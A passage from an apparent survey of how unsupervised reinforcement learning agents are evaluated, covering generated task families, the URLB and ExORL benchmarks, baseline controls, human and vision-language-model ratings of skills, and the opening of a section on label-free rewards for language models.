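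*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around such distractions, known as the "noisy-TV problem", as still unsolved, and proposes rewarding agents for improvements in prediction instead of errors. An agent can't get better at predicting a random television, so the television's appeal should fade. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the Atari games and had to build a new environment to demonstrate it, so a benchmark made only of games would have made prediction error look like a better reward than it is.

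### Generated tasks and held-out families

If people tend to choose tasks that suit a method, one remedy is to let a program generate them. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) used XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which a generator combines goals, objects and rules for how objects interact. The tasks came from two sets of a million combinations each. Pappalardo reserved 100,000 from each set for evaluation and used the rest for training, without their rewards.

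Pappalardo's method, ULEE, trains an agent on goals that it sets for itself. One policy searches for difficult goals, and a second practises those of medium difficulty, judged by how often it succeeds after several episodes of trying. On the held-out tasks in all three benchmarks, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as DIAYN. With so many tasks, a few lucky task choices are unlikely to have produced this lead.

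Generated tasks still reflect people's choices. The generator determines which objects and rules exist, and in this experiment it supplied both the training and test worlds. ULEE also needs a definition of a goal. By default, a goal is a particular count of each type of object in the grid, and the agent can change these counts by making objects interact. Alternatively, a goal can be the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. Pappalardo acknowledges that this choice builds in an assumption about which behaviours are worth mastering.

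Its effect is visible in a further test on classic MiniGrid tasks with different room layouts. This table uses the position-and-layout version of DIAYN and shows average returns over four runs after 20 episodes of adaptation.

| Task | Random | DIAYN, layout | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
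| Cross an empty room, 16 × 16 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| The same from random starts | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

On the two door tasks, ULEE with object counts averages 0.72 and DIAYN 0.05. On the two empty rooms, DIAYN averages 0.66 and ULEE 0.20. The runs in the empty rooms varied so much that it is uncertain which method is better there, but the door results are clear. Publishing results for only one pair of tasks could make either method look far better than the other, depending on the pair chosen.

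Testing on a *held-out family*, a type of task not used to design or tune the method, guards against this better than holding out individual tasks. A method tuned on a hundred running tasks may do well on a hundred new ones but still fail at picking up objects. The results are most useful when the evaluator reports each family separately, because a single average gives the most weight to the family with the most tasks, and that may depend only on which tasks were easy to program.

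Held-out task families have limits too. Researchers have to decide where one family ends and the next begins. After they have used a family for several years, it is no longer held out in practice, because they have kept the methods that do well on it.

### Reporting the worst case

In the ring, A and C tie on the mean, but a worst-case score separates them because A earns nothing on most goals. With such a score, the evaluator also does not need to decide how likely each task is, only which tasks are possible.

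On harder benchmarks, the strict worst-case score is often uninformative. In two of Pappalardo's three benchmarks, no method earned any return on 60% of the tasks after brief adaptation, so every agent's worst and median scores were 0. Pappalardo reports returns at several percentiles, which show how performance varies between easy and difficult tasks. In longer training on a fixed set of tasks, for example, the 20th and 40th percentiles show whether a higher mean comes from solving new tasks or from doing better on those the agent could already solve.

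Raw returns also make the worst case depend on each task's reward scale. If the maximum return is 1 on one task and 100 on another, an agent that gets 1 on the first and 50 on the second has its lowest return on the task it has mastered. Dividing each return by the maximum achievable on that task avoids this. If that maximum is unknown, the return of a strong agent trained on the task can be used instead.

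### Why no task set is neutral

A prior can treat all tasks equally only relative to some list of possibilities, and the evaluator must choose that list. Drawing goals uniformly from floor positions makes travel important, while drawing them uniformly from joint angles makes posture important. Evaluators make the same choice when they select features for a coverage grid.

Ollivier's priors don't require choosing features by hand, but they depend on ρ, the distribution of states in the training data. Goals for goal-reaching tasks are drawn from that data, so states the agent visited frequently are more likely to be goals. This is reasonable when all methods learn from one shared dataset. If each method collects its own data and the evaluator draws goals from it, an agent that never left its starting corner will mostly be tested on goals in that corner.

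Including every possible reward function does not help either. If each reward r is as likely as its opposite, −r, then running, standing still and falling over all have an average return of zero. Agents can then differ only in how well their skills let them respond to a given reward. As the white-noise example showed, this can favour an agent that stands still in a few places.

Ollivier makes the best case for uninformative priors, arguing that the environment contributes information. Even with random rewards, an agent has to learn which states it can reach and how long it takes to get there, which is useful for almost any task. Such a prior is a reasonable default when evaluators know nothing about how the agent will be used, but they usually know something. For example, a robot meant for a warehouse will have to cross rooms, stop at shelves and keep still while it is loaded, and the evaluator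 can ask the people who work there how often each happens.

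## Choosing how the agent is adapted to those tasks

The evaluator must choose how an agent trained without rewards will attempt the tasks. The agent may keep learning, choose among fixed skills, or attempt the tasks immediately, or the evaluator may train a new agent on the data the first agent recorded. Each procedure tests a different product of the unsupervised phase, so the same agents can rank differently on the same tasks.

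### Four routes to a task score

In *fine-tuning*, the agent starts the task with the weights from unsupervised training and adjusts all of them using the task reward. A high score shows that those weights were a good starting point, but not why. The policy may already have done something useful, or the network may only have learned helpful features of the state.

A *controller over frozen skills* is a new, higher-level policy that leaves the trained policy unchanged. It picks a code z, runs that skill for a set number of steps, and then picks again. METRA's results on later tasks came from this procedure. It measures how useful the existing skills are, including how well they combine, but if the task needs a movement that none of them contains, more training of the controller will not help.

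Zero-shot agents need a rule that turns a goal or a reward into a code. Many use *successor features*, which Zheng and colleagues also use to train the policy in CSF. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw. The total reward a skill can expect is then ψᵀw, where

ψ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

is the discounted sum of the features that the skill will encounter. The agent can learn ψ before anyone chooses w. When a task arrives, it estimates w from a sample of states labelled with rewards and runs the skill that fits. The score therefore credits the features as well as the skills.

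The last route discards the policy and keeps the data the agent collected. The evaluator calculates the task reward for every recorded step and trains a new agent on the result *offline*, without further interaction with the environment, so the evaluation measures only how well the original agent explored.

The adaptation method matters a great deal for the agent that explored the ring one quarter at a time and forgot each quarter as it moved on. A new agent trained on the data it collected could learn to reach any goal, but a controller or a zero-shot test can use only the last quarter, which the original agent still remembers, and fine-tuning has to start from there.

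### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

In 2021, *URLB* specified a fine-tuning procedure that later papers adopted. Its developers chose fine-tuning because it works with almost any method. Zero-shot tests with goals work only with agents that accept goals, and the developers knew of no general way to measure the diversity of data.

The benchmark has three simulated robots with four tasks each. The walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, flip and run. The quadruped has to stand, walk, jump and run. The third robot, an arm called Jaco, has to reach four different positions. The evaluator then

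1. trains an agent on each robot with an intrinsic reward for up to 2 million steps, saving copies at 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million;
2. copies the saved weights into a new agent for each task and empties its store of past experience;
3. fine-tunes that agent on the task reward for 100,000 steps;
4. divides its score by an expert's score on the same task.

The expert is an agent trained from scratch on the task reward for 2 million steps. A score of 1 means that the agent performed as well after 100,000 rewarded steps as the expert did after 2 million. When agents receive the state as numbers, the expert and all the competitors use the same learning algorithm, DDPG, which trains a policy together with a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward.

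*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reran the benchmark's eight methods alongside its own, Contrastive Intrinsic Control, with ten runs per task. The averages for each robot and the row without unsupervised training are calculated here from the paper's scores on individual tasks.

| Method | What it rewards | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | Entropy, with an encoder trained on skills | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
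| APT | Entropy | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| ProtoRL | Entropy | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| RND | Prediction error | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement | Disagreement among predictions | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| No unsupervised training | – | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| APS | Skills and entropy | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| DIAYN | Skills | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| ICM | Prediction error | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
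| SMM | Skills and entropy | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Four of the nine methods had lower average scores than an agent that skipped the unsupervised phase and trained on the task for 100,000 steps. Scores varied widely between robots. DIAYN scored more than twice as high as the agent without pretraining on the quadruped but less than a third as high on the arm, so a benchmark made only of quadrupeds would have made skill discovery look much better.

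*URLB* had already reported that skill-discovery methods lagged behind the other two families and that starting from random weights was competitive with most methods. Random weights did worse when agents learned from images, which suggests that part of the benefit of unsupervised training there came from learning to interpret images. Longer unsupervised training did not reliably improve results, which stayed flat or got worse in 9 of 18 combinations of robot, input and method family.

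Laskin and colleagues presented CIC as the first skill-discovery method to lead the benchmark. On their main measure, the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which drops the best and worst quarter of runs, CIC scored 0.77 and APS scored 0.43. However, CIC's intrinsic reward is only an entropy estimate, and its skills are used to train the encoder in which the agent measures distances. When Laskin and colleagues added a discriminator term to the reward, the average score on the walker and quadruped fell from 0.78 to 0.62. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* therefore counts CIC as an entropy method. With CIC classified this way, entropy methods take the first three places in the table, and skill-discovery methods still rank below them.

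### How close the benchmark is to its ceiling

Later methods scored closer to the expert. Papers often report the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from the expert's score. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) reports a gap of 15.47% for its method, CeSD, against 25.44% for the method from *Behavior Contrastive Learning*. In *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave agents access to their own past experience at every step. With this access, RND reached an IQM of 86% and a gap of 16%.

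However, an agent can score higher than the expert. The agent in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), which learns from images and plans its actions, scored 938 on the walker's flip, where the expert scored 799. It also came close to the expert or beat it at standing, walking, jumping and reaching. It fell short at running, scoring 596 to the expert's 796 with the walker and 642 to the expert's 888 with the quadruped.

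Agents that learn from state numbers also fall short at running. Among the 20 that Zhao and colleagues tested, the best reached 70% of the expert's score on the walker's run and 68% on the quadruped's. The other walker and quadruped tasks leave much less room for improvement, so a new method that runs far better may hardly raise its average. The IQM can also exclude the weakest results altogether. Scores on single tasks are therefore more informative.

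### How the procedure changes the ranking

Some of the progress may have little to do with unsupervised learning. Zhao and colleagues found that narrowing one layer of the standard networks from 1,024 units to 256 raised the IQM of the existing methods by 25%. They used the narrower version for their main results, which reverse the order of two familiar methods.

| Average score, all 12 tasks | Disagreement | CIC |
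|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both rows show the published scores divided by the expert scores that Laskin and colleagues give. CIC beat Disagreement on all 12 tasks in the first comparison but lost to it on 10 in the second. Many of the differences in the second are within the variation between runs, so they don't establish that Disagreement is better. But Disagreement's score rose by 0.31 with no change to its intrinsic reward, and that gain is larger than CIC's original lead. Network width may not explain all of the gain, since the two implementations could also differ in other ways.

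The size of the skill code can also decide a comparison. CIC gives each skill a code of 64 numbers. Laskin and colleagues found that with fewer than ten numbers, CIC's zero-shot scores were poor and apparently no better than those of methods such as DIAYN. The benchmark's settings give SMM 4 numbers, APS 10 and DIAYN 16. Larger codes may not work for those methods, as Laskin and colleagues argue, but comparing the methods at one code size each cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the code size.

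Before fine-tuning a skill-discovery agent, the evaluator has to pick a skill to start from. Laskin and colleagues used the first 4,000 of the 100,000 steps for this. They set all 64 numbers in the skill's code to the same value, tried evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and kept the one that earned the most reward. They then fine-tuned for the remaining 96,000 steps. CeSD started from a randomly drawn skill instead.

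These procedures favour different agents. Suppose one agent has ten skills, one of which earns 800 on the task while the other nine earn nothing, and a second agent has ten skills that each earn 300. If the evaluator picks each agent's best skill, the first agent starts at 800 and the second at 300. If the evaluator picks a skill at random, the first agent's expected starting score is 80 and the second's is still 300. Searching for the best skill favours agents with varied skills, but only if the few codes the evaluator tries include the code for the useful skill.

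The learning algorithm used to maximise the intrinsic reward also matters. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from experience collected by its current policy, while an *off-policy* algorithm can reuse older experience. *An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* (Mohamed et al., 2022) compared the two using objectives based on mutual information. The on-policy versions covered more states, but the off-policy versions needed less experience to adapt to later tasks, so an evaluator who scored only coverage would have chosen the on-policy versions even though they adapt more slowly. The paper also found that regularising the discriminator and choosing its architecture carefully improved results on later tasks, so a poorly tuned baseline may lose for reasons unrelated to its objective.

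URLB uses one algorithm throughout, with good reason. Earlier work ran curiosity methods on one algorithm and entropy methods on another, which confounded the effect of the reward with that of the algorithm. But the shared algorithm may suit some rewards better than others, and the resulting ranking holds only for that algorithm.

### Scoring the data instead of the policy

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested the same eight methods offline, using a framework called ExORL. Each method, along with an agent that acted at random, explored a robot's environment for 1 million steps in the standard setting. The researchers then added the task rewards to the recorded steps and used five learning algorithms to train new agents on this data.

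On the walker, data from ICM, ProtoRL and APS, one method from each family, gave similar results, all much better than random data. In tests with datasets of 100,000 to 10 million steps, DIAYN's data worked best at small sizes and ICM's at large sizes, although both methods had scored below an untrained agent on average in the fine-tuning results above. More data improved the results for all methods, whereas half of URLB's results had not improved with longer training.

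A plausible explanation for ICM's rise is that a curious agent keeps moving on to whatever it cannot yet predict, so its last policy may be a poor starting point even though its records contain plenty of good walking. Fine-tuning uses the policy, while offline training uses the records. However, the offline agent also gets more information about the task, since in the standard setting it sees rewards for 1 million steps, ten times as many as in URLB. The experiments with different amounts of data covered only two tasks, the walker's walk and run.

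ExORL confirms the earlier result in one respect, because exploration was again sometimes worse than none. On the arm, data from random actions beat data from every unsupervised method. Yarats and colleagues explain that the exploring agents moved the arm outside the useful workspace, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point, where the rewards were.

The choice of offline algorithm can distort this test. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, failed on exploratory data because most of those actions serve no particular task. TD3, an algorithm designed for agents that collect their own experience, did best on this data. TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, struggled with exploratory data but did best on data from an agent trained for the task being tested. An evaluator who used only behaviour cloning could conclude that exploration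 produces bad data.

### Controls for a head start

A task score after adaptation reflects both what the agent learned without rewards and what it learned from rewards during adaptation. To separate the two, the evaluator can train an agent from scratch for the same number of rewarded steps. The row without unsupervised training in the table above is this control. Some methods scored worse than it on average, so their reward-free phase hurt performance overall.

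A stricter control gives the agent trained from scratch the same total budget as the pretrained agent. For a single URLB task, the expert comes close to this control, with 2 million steps against 2.1 million, and it beats every method in the table on average. Anyone who knows the task in advance and can supply rewards throughout would have done better with ordinary training. The case for unsupervised training is stronger when one pretrained agent is used for many tasks. Covering the four tasks on one robot takes 2.4 million steps with unsupervised training and 8 million with four experts. Splitting the 2.4 million steps equally would give each agent trained from scratch 600,000 steps, between the benchmark's two reference points of 100,000 and 2 million.

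For a controller over frozen skills, the matching baseline is a controller over untrained skills, with the same number of codes and the same duration. A controller that holds each choice for 25 steps makes 40 decisions in a 1,000-step episode instead of 1,000, which may make learning easier whatever the skills do. This baseline matters because most of the trained skills in the maze experiments by Campos and colleagues went no further than a policy with random weights.

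A meaningless reward can serve as a control during the unsupervised phase. Laskin and colleagues gave a one-legged hopping robot a constant reward of 1 per step and compared it with DIAYN and ICM. In the Gym version, where the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, the constant reward produced the highest task score, followed by DIAYN and then ICM. In the DeepMind Control version, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, only ICM scored clearly above zero. As in Breakout, ending the episode on failure gives the agent information about the task, which could account for much of DIAYN's success in the Gym version.

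Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on their own addition, which also enlarges the network. Without unsupervised training, the addition brought no significant gain on the quadruped, so the larger network alone does not explain the improvement.

Newer papers include some of these controls. Pappalardo (2026) includes a random baseline, which did about as well as ULEE with object counts in the empty room with random starts. Cathomen and colleagues (2025) compared their learned skills with a hand-designed lower level. This comparison shows how much better the skills could be, but not whether training them was necessary.

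*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) is the most direct recent test of whether skills help. Its agent, Wayfarer, chooses between ordinary game actions and *options*, which are skills with a rule for when to stop. Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without options for the same 100 million frames, on ten difficult games with three runs each. Options multiplied the median score by 2.51, the interquartile mean by 1.44 and the mean by 1.21. The benefit is clear on all three measures, but its size depends heavily on which one is used.

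Another version used the options only to explore and never learned when to choose them. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall, so the full agent's advantage probably comes from more than better data. Wayfarer keeps training its options while it learns the game, so this tests the complete system rather than frozen skills. Removing the options also removes both the behaviours the agent discovered and its commitment to one behaviour for many steps. Giving the agent untrained options of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from commitment alone.

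## Comparing agents with human behaviour and human or model judgement

Testing an agent on later tasks requires someone to write a reward for each task. An evaluator can instead measure how closely the agent's experience resembles that of human players in the same environment. Evaluators can also show recordings of the agent to people, or to a model that can describe video, and ask for a judgement. Methods such as DIAYN and METRA include neither standard in their rewards. But some methods learn from human movements or human labels, and for these the metric again overlaps with the training objective.

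### Three intrinsic measures and human play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked whether measures that need no task reward agree with the task reward or with human behaviour. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge). One agent acted at random, one never acted, and one learned from the game's reward with PPO, a standard algorithm. The other four used ICM or RND, each with and without the game's reward. They also recorded all but the two ICM agents in Minecraft, where the task is to chop wood. The data covered 26 agent-environment pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps.

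They shrank every image to 8×8 grey pixels with four brightness levels and treated identical results as the same image x. From the counts over each agent's lifetime, they calculated three measures:

- *Input entropy*, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy of the images the agent sees.
- *Information gain* is the amount by which the agent's data reduce uncertainty about which image follows a given image and action.
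- *Empowerment*, I(x′; a | x), is the mutual information between the action a and the next image x′, given the current image. If four equally likely actions always lead to four different images, it is 2 bits. If the action makes no difference, it is 0.

To define *human similarity*, Matusch and colleagues used recordings of people, with about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for Minecraft. If A is the set of reduced images the agent saw and H the set the people saw, the similarity is

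S = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

which is the number of shared images divided by the number that either side saw.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | – |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players. They also suggest using these objectives as evaluation metrics where no reward or human recording exists.

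### How much of the correlation is built in

Input entropy and human similarity are computed from the same reduced images, and both can rise just because an agent sees more of them. In a constructed example, the people saw 100 distinct images, and each agent saw all of its images equally often.

| Agent | Distinct images | Shared with people | Human similarity | Input entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
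| Narrow | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |
| Broad | 200 | 60 | 0.25 | 7.6 bits |
| Very broad | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 11.0 bits |

The broad agent beats the narrow one on both measures, even though the human players never saw 70% of what it sees. The very broad agent has seen everything the people saw, but its similarity drops because it has also seen 1,900 other images. The link therefore doesn't always hold, and it can reverse for agents that explore much more than people do. In the real data, no agent had a similarity above 0.035. The agents played each Atari game for 100 million frames, 400 times as many as the people did, so most of their images probably matched nothing the people saw.

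The idle agent also raises the correlation, because it sees almost nothing and ranks last or nearly last on every measure. The two columns for six agents show the correlations with human similarity without this agent, recalculated from the published values. These columns do not appear in the paper.

| Game | Entropy, seven agents | Entropy, six agents | Task reward, seven agents | Task reward, six agents |
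|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In Breakout and Seaquest, entropy still predicts human similarity better than task reward does. In Montezuma's Revenge, task reward predicts it better, because the agent with by far the highest game reward also resembled the human players most. In Minecraft, the most human-like of the four active agents had the lowest entropy. Six agents are too few for a reliable correlation, and a single agent can decide the result. Much of the overall correlation of 0.89 apparently comes from the difference between agents that act and one that does not, so it is little help in choosing between two working methods.

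In one of two relevant checks in their appendices, Matusch and colleagues replaced the overlap of sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which accounts for how often each image occurs. Human similarity then correlated at 0.77 with input entropy, 0.67 with information gain and 0.66 with empowerment, but only 0.26 with task reward. This counts against the idea that the number of distinct images explains everything, although the check still uses the same reduced images.

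The second check concerned information gain. The main version counts each transition once, however often the agent repeats it. Counting every repeat changes the correlation with human similarity from 0.79 to −0.36. Matusch and colleagues defend the main version by arguing that these environments are nearly deterministic, so seeing a transition once is enough to learn it. That is reasonable, but it also makes information gain close to a count of distinct transitions. Information gain correlates at 0.95 with input entropy, so agreement between the two measures is weak independent evidence for either.

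All these measures were computed from stored data, and no agent was trained on them directly, although ICM and RND pursued related rewards. By Goodhart's law, the correlations may not hold if agents are trained to maximise the measures. In Minecraft, for example, the random agent had the highest input entropy, which Matusch and colleagues attribute to camera movements that produce many different images. An agent trained to maximise this entropy might learn to spin the camera and do little else.

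Human similarity also does not account for the order of the images, the time spent on each or the actions taken. Matusch and colleagues say they do not know what instructions the players received, so the recordings may show people pursuing the game's task more than exploring freely.

### Ratings of the Meta Motivo humanoid

People can also judge an agent directly. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body whose state has 358 numbers. It learns without task rewards, partly from about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people, and attempts new tasks zero-shot. During training, a discriminator learns to tell recorded movements from the agent's, and the policy earns more reward when its states resemble the recorded ones.

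The researchers compared Meta Motivo with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that they trained from scratch on every task, keeping the best of five runs. Fifty people watched clips of both agents on the same tasks. They judged whether each agent had solved the task and which one moved more naturally.

| Measure | TD3 | Meta Motivo |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, 45 reward tasks | 249.7 | 151.7 |
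| Judged more human-like, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| Goal poses reached, 50 poses | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more human-like, goal poses | 6% | 69% |

TD3 scores higher than the other agent on both automatic measures but lower on both ratings. On the reward tasks, the raters considered the two agents about equally successful, which suggests that much of TD3's extra return made no difference they could see. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the disagreement to underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed does not depend on what the arms do, so it does not encourage TD3 to move them as a person would.

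However, the ratings overlap with Meta Motivo's training objective, which rewarded its policy for resembling human movement, while TD3 was trained without human data. The result shows that this part of the training worked and that return does not measure its effect, but not how Meta Motivo would compare with a method that learned from the same recordings. ASE, an earlier zero-shot method that did so, averaged a return of 105.7 in the same tests, but the raters compared Meta Motivo only with TD3.

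The overall preference also hides specific failures. Meta Motivo never reached any of the seven lying or sitting poses, while TD3 reached all seven every time. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground and others unlike those in its motion-capture data. Someone who needs a robot that can get down on the floor would learn this from the scores for individual poses, not from the 69%.

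### What raters notice and what they overlook

Raters can object to faults that nobody thought to include in a reward. Lindner and colleagues relied on this when their discriminator measure failed. Ratings also put methods with different rewards on a common scale, which is why *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses them. Participants see four videos in random order and give each a single rating on a five-point scale for both how well the robot moved and whether it followed the instruction. A middling rating could therefore mean that the robot followed the instruction but moved clumsily, or that it moved well without following the instruction. Meta Motivo's raters answered the two questions separately, which avoids this ambiguity.

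Even when evaluators are asked about human-likeness separately from task success, success can affect their judgement. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), 22 evaluators tried to tell agents from people. Some agents often failed the task, which immediately gave them away as non-human. When the task was to turn a pen in a simulated hand, the evaluators often found no reliable cue, and the best agents fooled them almost as often as random guessing would produce. The paper concludes that these agents move almost like people, but the evaluators may have been unable to judge such finger movements. Adding a visibly poor agent would help decide between these explanations, because competent evaluators should still recognise it as non-human.

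Clips of real people are another useful control. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) allows human clips among the agent clips that raters rank, which shows how high real human movement scores.

The way researchers count votes also affects the result. In the survey for *Task Tokens* (2025), a method for adapting models like Meta Motivo, participants picked the most human-like of three shuffled clips, one of which always came from Task Tokens. The paper defines the win rate against a rival as the votes for Task Tokens divided by the total votes for the two methods. As written, this formula includes questions in which the rival did not appear. If a rival appeared in half of 40 questions and all methods were equally good, Task Tokens would receive 13.3 votes on average and the rival 6.7, for a win rate of 67%. Counting only the questions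 that showed both methods would give 50%.

A short clip of one skill does not show how many others the agent has or whether the skill works from a different starting point. METRA's humanoid could look competent in a clip from its usual starting point, although its skills were of little use from random ones. Viewers also cannot easily see the joint torques, which might damage a real robot. Resemblance to people is a poor standard for a four-legged robot, or for any task where an unfamiliar movement works better.

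### Scores from vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes images or video as input and produces text, so it can replace human raters at low cost. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure diversity. Its method, GGSD, trains simulated robots to play one-on-one games, such as sumo for ants and boxing for humanoids, against earlier versions of themselves. Each robot has five or six skills and is rewarded for winning and for using each skill in a way that a discriminator can recognise.

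To score a set of skills, Rho and colleagues

1. record one five-second clip of each skill, starting from a reset;
2. have Gemini-3.6-Flash describe each clip in words;
3. use an embedding model to turn each description into a list of numbers, eᵢ, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists;
4. average the distance 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of skills.

If the model sees no interpretable behaviour, it has to answer "no semantic meaning", and every pair that includes this clip counts as 0.

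Over three training runs, GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. GGSD's reward did not use the captions, and the metric can distinguish a punch from a guard without anyone choosing coordinates. But as with the Vendi Score, the result depends on the similarity function, which here consists of two commercial models and a prompt. The embedding model is Gemini-Embedding-2 in the paper's main text but gemini-embedding-001 in its appendix, so it is unclear which one produced the published distances.

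Scoring every pair that includes an uninterpretable clip as 0 mixes diversity with interpretability. Five skills form ten pairs, so one uninterpretable clip sets four of them to 0. Suppose one method has three clear skills at a distance of 0.4 from each other and two uninterpretable ones, while another has five clear skills at a distance of 0.2. Averaged over all ten pairs, the first method scores 0.12 and the second 0.20, although the first method's clear skills are twice as far apart. Reporting the number of uninterpretable clips alongside the score would show whether a method scored higher because its skills were more diverse or because more of them were interpretable.

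The score also favours behaviour that is easy to put into words. A robot trained with Periodic Skill Discovery to jog at ten tempos might receive ten nearly identical captions. Conversely, two clips of the same skill can receive differently worded captions and so appear to show different skills. Captioning several recordings of one skill would show how large this error is.

The prompts narrow the comparison further. For the ant, the model must answer "no semantic meaning" if it cannot identify a useful task for the behaviour. For the arm, the model has to name only the region of the table the arm moves over. GGSD's arm learned air hockey, and each of its skills moves the hand to one region and holds it there, which fits this prompt well. Another method's arm could make five distinct gestures over one spot and score close to 0.

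In other respects the metric probably undervalues GGSD. Rho and colleagues found that the arm strikes the puck by switching between skills, and that the boxer punches harder after another skill has made it lean back. Clips of single skills cannot show such combinations. METRA is also at a disadvantage, because its code can take any value in a five-dimensional space but the test used only five codes, each with a single 1 and four zeros. The test left out the opposites of these codes, which METRA's reward pushes in the opposite directions.

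Rho and colleagues also let people control the robots by choosing skills in real time. Five participants, including two of the paper's co-authors, practised for up to five minutes and then succeeded in at least 84% of trials on each of three new tasks. This is better evidence than any caption that the skills are usable, because the skills had to work in sequence. However, nobody tried the same tasks with the skills of DIAYN, DADS or METRA.

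Model judgements need checking against human ones. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which generates robot tasks as program code, showed 50 participants task descriptions with videos of a robot to test whether their judgements of success matched those of its automatic success detector. Rho and colleagues describe no comparable check of their captions or distances. One could show people pairs of clips and test whether the pairs they find most different also have the largest distances.

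### When the judge resembles the training signal

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) trains agents on a quantity much like GGSD's diversity score. A language model describes the agent's states, and the agent earns reward for reaching states whose descriptions are far apart. Rho and colleagues adapted their metric from this distance but did not include the language-guided method in their comparison, so the overlap did not affect their ranking. If someone added that method, its score would largely reflect its own training objective. Switching to a different language model would remove the quirks of the first one, but both would still reward differences that are easy to describe.

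*COLLIE* uses human judgement more simply, without a language model. A labeller marks short segments of behaviour as good, neutral or bad, and training scales METRA's reward up near good states and down near bad ones. In most experiments the labeller was a script. For an ant that should go north, the script labelled a state bad unless y ≥ |x|.

The main metric, *safe state coverage*, applies the same rule, adding 1 for every safe cell visited and subtracting 1 for every unsafe cell. COLLIE scored 1,333 on this task and METRA scored −1,426. Yet the published averages imply that METRA visited more cells, roughly 2,400 to COLLIE's 1,400. METRA's score is negative because about 80% of the cells it visited were unsafe under a rule it had no way of learning. An adapted version of DoDont is a fairer comparison because it also receives guidance about desirable behaviour. It scored 1,307, and its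 difference from COLLIE is well within the variation between runs, although COLLIE clearly beat it when the ant had to stay inside a circle.

The later tasks also overlap with the labelling rule, since the ant loses 20 points for every step in an area the rule forbids. Averaged over all skills, COLLIE earned 1,054 on the northward task and METRA earned −1,897. If the user picks each method's best skill, the gap shrinks, with scores of 1,460 for COLLIE and 1,249 for METRA, because some of METRA's skills happen to go north.

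In a small experiment, people replaced the script and labelled drawings of the ant's paths for the circle task. Coverage was 361, compared with 362 with the script. The researchers had told the labellers what the task required, so the result shows that people can apply a given rule accurately enough for training, but not which behaviours they would have preferred without one.

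## Testing language models trained without labelled answers

A language model can learn from a reward that it computes from its own answers, which makes it especially easy for training and evaluation to overlap. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths questions, a program compares the model's answer with a stored correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Correct answers to hard questions are expensive to collect, so in 2025 researchers began to replace these rewards with ones that need no labels. The test questions usually have known answers, so evaluators can calculate a task score, which robot researchers lack. But evaluators can calculate it in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether training helped.

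### How a model can reward itself

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one, so repeated attempts at a question can end in different answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs into those that measure agreement between attempts and those that measure confidence within a single attempt.

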